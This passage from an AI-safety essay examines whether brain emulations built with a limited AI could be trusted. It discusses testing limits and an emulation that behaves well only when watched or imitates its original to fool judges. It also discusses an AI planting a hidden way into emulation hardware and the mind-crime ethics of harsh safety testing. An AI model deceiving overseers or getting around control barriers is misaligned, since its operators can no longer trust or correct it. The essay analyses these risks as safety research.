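For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the testers can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

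That would be good enough for many purposes, but perhaps not for an emulation that will think for 1,000 years. If it makes 100 important decisions a year, it will make 100,000 in total, and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 100 serious failures. To rule out failure rates that would produce more than one serious failure, the testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If the testers ask 30 different questions, each in 100 slightly different wordings, they may have little more than 30 independent trials. The rule of three then excludes only failure rates above about 10%. Testing many copies doesn't help much, because every copy has the same serotonin error and will probably fail on the same questions.

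The most serious problem is that the calculation covers only the kinds of situation that the testers tried. An examiner who has watched someone drive 3,000 times in good weather has not learned how they drive on ice. The emulation answers test questions while its operators can switch it off, but under the plan it may end up thinking a thousand times faster than anyone who could stop it. A person who is honest only when watched would pass every ordinary test. The testers could learn more by making the emulation believe that it has already escaped or taken control, but they would have to deceive it very thoroughly.

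The volunteer is dead by then, so she would have to take the tests beforehand to give the testers a baseline. At ten minutes each, 3,000 tests would take her 500 hours.

### Letting the AI build only the equipment

Developers might avoid these problems by having the AI design only brain scanners and fast computers, and leaving everything else to human scientists. The AI would need to know optics, chemistry and electronics. It would also need to know which proteins to label, but scientists could give it a list of names.

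This would remove almost all the human modelling from the AI, but would leave the neuroscience to people. One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* ranked the steps by how soon AI could speed them up, from soonest to latest: tracing neurons through images, predicting a nervous system's activity from its wiring, getting more information out of each image, engineering the microscopes, and managing the manufacture and repair of so many of them. An AI restricted to equipment could help with most of these steps, but not with predicting how a nervous system behaves.

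It also couldn't help much when a simulation disagrees with living tissue. AI assistants could quickly rule out ordinary mistakes, but finding what the researchers have overlooked takes a deep understanding of the field. Another participant worried that a team would keep adjusting its model until the fit looked excellent and never notice that the model was wrong. A developer with an 18-month lead over its rivals would hardly have time to leave this stage to unaided humans, who have been trying to emulate a worm with 300 neurons for well over a decade.

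So the developers would be tempted to let the AI do the neuroscience. In an online discussion of pivotal acts, one commenter thought that a limited AI could probably design the ultra-fast computers, but that getting it to do neuroscience well would be harder. An AI that could do this would have to be fairly general, and a limited AI is meant not to be.

How damaging this is depends on what "general" means. Neuroscience requires an AI that can measure an unfamiliar system, form theories about it and notice when they fail. It doesn't obviously require knowing what embarrassment is, so a system could have general methods and still be ignorant of people. But those methods would let it learn about people if it had a reason to, and a project on the human brain would give it plenty of material. Keeping it ignorant would also mean withholding much of the neuroscience literature. Filtering out material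 on depressed patients, for example, would remove the evidence that serotonin matters, because a paper may move from synapses to patients within a page.

### A general tissue emulator

Another commenter in that discussion proposed a way for the AI to do the biology without ever working on people. A limited AI would build a nanotechnological system that can scan and emulate living tissue without damaging it. The system would learn to do this on tissue from outside the brain, or perhaps on very small brains, until it could handle tissue in general. Without the AI's help, people would then test the system on increasingly complex animals and finally use it on a human. The commenter admitted that the emulations would be rather inefficient.

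This is a much better reply than restricting the AI to equipment. The AI would supply the rules for how cells behave, the part people find hardest, and it would never need a human scan. The finished emulator would contain a human model as soon as somebody used it to emulate a human, but it would be a tool with no plans of its own.

A method that works on other tissue may not work on a human brain. Liver cells don't store memories, so an emulator could copy a liver perfectly and still have the wrong rules for learning. Lab-grown brain organoids contain the right kind of cell. But as a participant in the dialogue on davidad's proposal noted, an organoid has no behaviour, so researchers can compare its firing patterns with the emulation's but can't check whether the emulation still works. With a worm, they could test whether the emulation remembers where the original had learned to look for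 food.

Some processes may also exist only in a whole brain. Rhythmic waves of activity appear almost automatically in any network of neurons with feedback. Some of these rhythms may be essential to thought and others may be side effects. Researchers would have to look at behaviour to tell them apart.

The commenter wanted to test the emulator on animals because they have behaviour to observe. An emulated mouse that runs a familiar maze correctly is good evidence that the emulator preserves memory, but much weaker evidence that it preserves character. If the emulator gets serotonin slightly wrong, the mouse may be a little bolder than before, and nobody would notice or mind. Tests on mice can't show whether the same error would make a scientist ruthless, because mice don't do things like make and break promises. Monkeys would be a better test, since they live in groups and sometimes deceive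 each other. But that is also a reason to keep the AI away from them, because an AI that had studied how monkeys form alliances and hide food from rivals would know a good deal about minds like ours.

The developers would therefore have to stop the AI's work early, perhaps at fish or mice, and rely on people for the rest. If a fault appears only in humans, people would be the first to discover it, in an emulated human.

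### Keeping the AI away from the emulation

Developers could also let the AI do unlimited neuroscience but never give it a human scan or access to the computers that run the emulations. This would stop it from learning psychology by experimenting on an emulation. It would miss roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits of information about the brain's wiring, since a human brain has about 170 trillion synapses and each takes perhaps 100 bits to describe.

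The developers would have trouble keeping information about human psychology from the AI, because the first emulations will probably malfunction. If an emulation becomes suspicious and irritable after three days, its operators will want help from the AI that worked out the emulation rules. They could describe the symptoms, and a thousand reports of 1,000 bits each would total only a million bits, a tiny fraction of what is in the scan. But the reports would reveal how people normally behave and what worries those in charge, which is what the developers wanted to hide. The operators could instead tell the AI that neurons in a certain region fire 4% too often, but they would first have to trace the suspicion to its cause in the cells, which is the hard part of the problem and the reason they wanted help.

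An AI that designed the computers running the emulations could also leave itself a way in if it wanted access to them. The operators could have their own engineers check the design, or use the AI's work only for the parts they fully understand, but these precautions would slow the project. And if the AI already has a motive to get at the emulations, its developers are relying on the barrier that keeps it from them, and no longer on its ignorance of humans.

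### Letting people judge

The most natural reply is that the AI doesn't have to decide which differences matter. The volunteer's husband, friends and colleagues can talk to the emulation and say whether it is still her. They know her values even though they couldn't write them down, and no one has to explain anything to the AI.

This reply also draws on one of the main arguments against human models. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argued that human approval of an AI's work is better evidence when the AI knows little about what people approve of. A STEM AI wouldn't know how to build an emulation that merely seemed right to the emulated person's friends. If it does seem right to them, the most likely reason is that it is right, or close to it.

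But in judging the AI's work, the friends are also talking to the emulation, which has the volunteer's memories and knows what they expect of her. Suppose the emulation has lost its conscience in the way Yudkowsky feared. It would remember how she used to comfort people and know that its operators will switch it off if it fails, so it would have both the ability and a reason to imitate her. The judges would face the same difficulty that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid, and the AI's ignorance of people would not help them.

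The judges could also look inside the emulation. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a participant distinguished human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which behave like people but work differently. He suggested checking whether an emulation's responses have causes like those of the same responses in a living brain, and he was fairly confident that such experiments would show which kind of system it was. The judges might catch an emulation that only pretends to be sorry this way, if scientists know what real regret looks like in neurons. Scientists mostly don't know that yet, so this defence depends on understanding the brain's psychology and not just its cells, though human scientists are the ones who would need that understanding.

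People would also have trouble keeping up with the emulation. To find out whether it stays sane for ten years, its operators have to run it for ten years of its own time, which takes less than four days at 1,000 times real time. If the emulation is awake 16 hours a day, that produces about 58,000 waking hours. One judge watching recordings at normal speed for 2,000 hours a year would need 29 years to review them. A team could watch a small sample, or use a language model to pick out the worrying parts. Such a model would contain a great deal of information about people, and the operators would have to rely on its output for the most important question in the project.

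Linssen and Koene expect different people and organisations to accept different trade-offs between accuracy and cost, since no emulation will match its original in every respect. A husband might reject an emulation of his wife that no longer laughs at his jokes, while a safety team would accept it if its mathematical ability were intact. For a pivotal act, what matters is the judgement of everyone affected, most of whom have never met the volunteer.

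A careful developer could combine these replies. The AI would design the equipment and work out the rules from animal tissue, and people would do the scanning, the repairs and the judging. Apart from the leaks, this answers the claim that the AI must model humans. But it leaves human scientists with the slowest and most delicate work while rival developers are catching up, and each delay would give the scientists another reason to ask the AI for help.

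### Mind crime

An emulation that is good enough to trust can probably also suffer. Mind crime, the mistreatment of a mind inside a computation, is a remote worry for an AI that only predicts which film a subscriber will like, but a much more immediate one for a project that has to run emulated people to find out what is wrong with them.

Yudkowsky wanted to test small pieces of brain because an AI that checked its work by running millions of hypothetical brains for ten seconds each might be creating millions of people and killing them ten seconds later. But such tests can miss an error that is the same everywhere. The most reliable way to find such an error is to run a whole brain and see what kind of person it is. The 3,000 trials raise a similar problem. If each uses a fresh copy that lives for a week, the testers will have created and ended 3,000 people, or copies of one person, who lived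 for a combined total of about 58 years.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine how this could go wrong. In their story, a company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and monkeys, and by 2080 it is ready to emulate a human. It builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, averaging many of her settings across them. At first she is barely coherent. The company adjusts her by trial and error, and after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. It takes roughly another million years before she can think clearly.

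Then the safety tests start. The company makes Emma believe she has escaped and offers her chances to copy herself or destroy her enemies. Whenever she chooses wrongly, it erases her memory and alters her mind. It also puts her through bereavement and betrayal to see whether her goals survive. This stage lasts about ten million years for Emma, but less than two years in the outside world.

Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment, including creating Emma for the company's own purposes, destroying her copies, deceiving and brainwashing her, making her suffer and confining her. They argue that there is a strong presumption against creating emulations until somebody has worked out how to make them safe ethically. They don't think this is impossible, and they don't predict that emulations will be treated exactly as Emma is.

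The company could plead self-defence, since an unsafe emulation might be a danger to everyone. Bradley and Saad answer that the early, confused versions of Emma threatened nobody, and that the company can hardly use a danger it created as an excuse. The company could also compensate Emma with a great deal of pleasure afterwards. Bradley and Saad reply that being kind to Emma later doesn't cancel the injury, and that a later copy's happiness does nothing for an earlier copy the company deleted.

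A pivotal act that relied on one volunteer would avoid some of this. Emma begins in such confusion because she is a mixture of thousands of people, whereas an accurate copy of a single brain might be coherent from the start. The volunteer could also agree to the tests in advance, as people do in psychology experiments that involve some deception. Her consent would matter for copies that think as she did, but it would matter less for a flawed copy, which may no longer want what she wanted and is the most likely to suffer.

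Mandelbaum discusses a biological theory of consciousness, on which feelings depend on the particular material of the brain, so a program would have none. He doesn't claim the theory is true, but if it were, emulations couldn't suffer. He doubts that the plan would work in that case. Wanting something seems to involve feeling, so an emulation without feelings might want nothing, and it would then have no reason to work on AI safety or anything else. Its operators would have to learn how brains produce motivation and build it in, which would require the detailed understanding of people that emulation was meant to make unnecessary.

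If emulations can suffer, someone has to notice when they do, and an AI without human models is poorly equipped to do so. It would see an emulation in despair as a network with unusual firing rates, and might restart the program a thousand times while looking for the fault, unaware that this could matter. Its operators could give it a rule, as with serotonin, to stop whenever activity in the circuits for pain passes a certain level. But Bradley and Saad also warn of "alien harms", kinds of suffering that humans can't undergo or imagine. An emulation with faulty chemistry might well be capable of them, and nobody would know where to set the limit.
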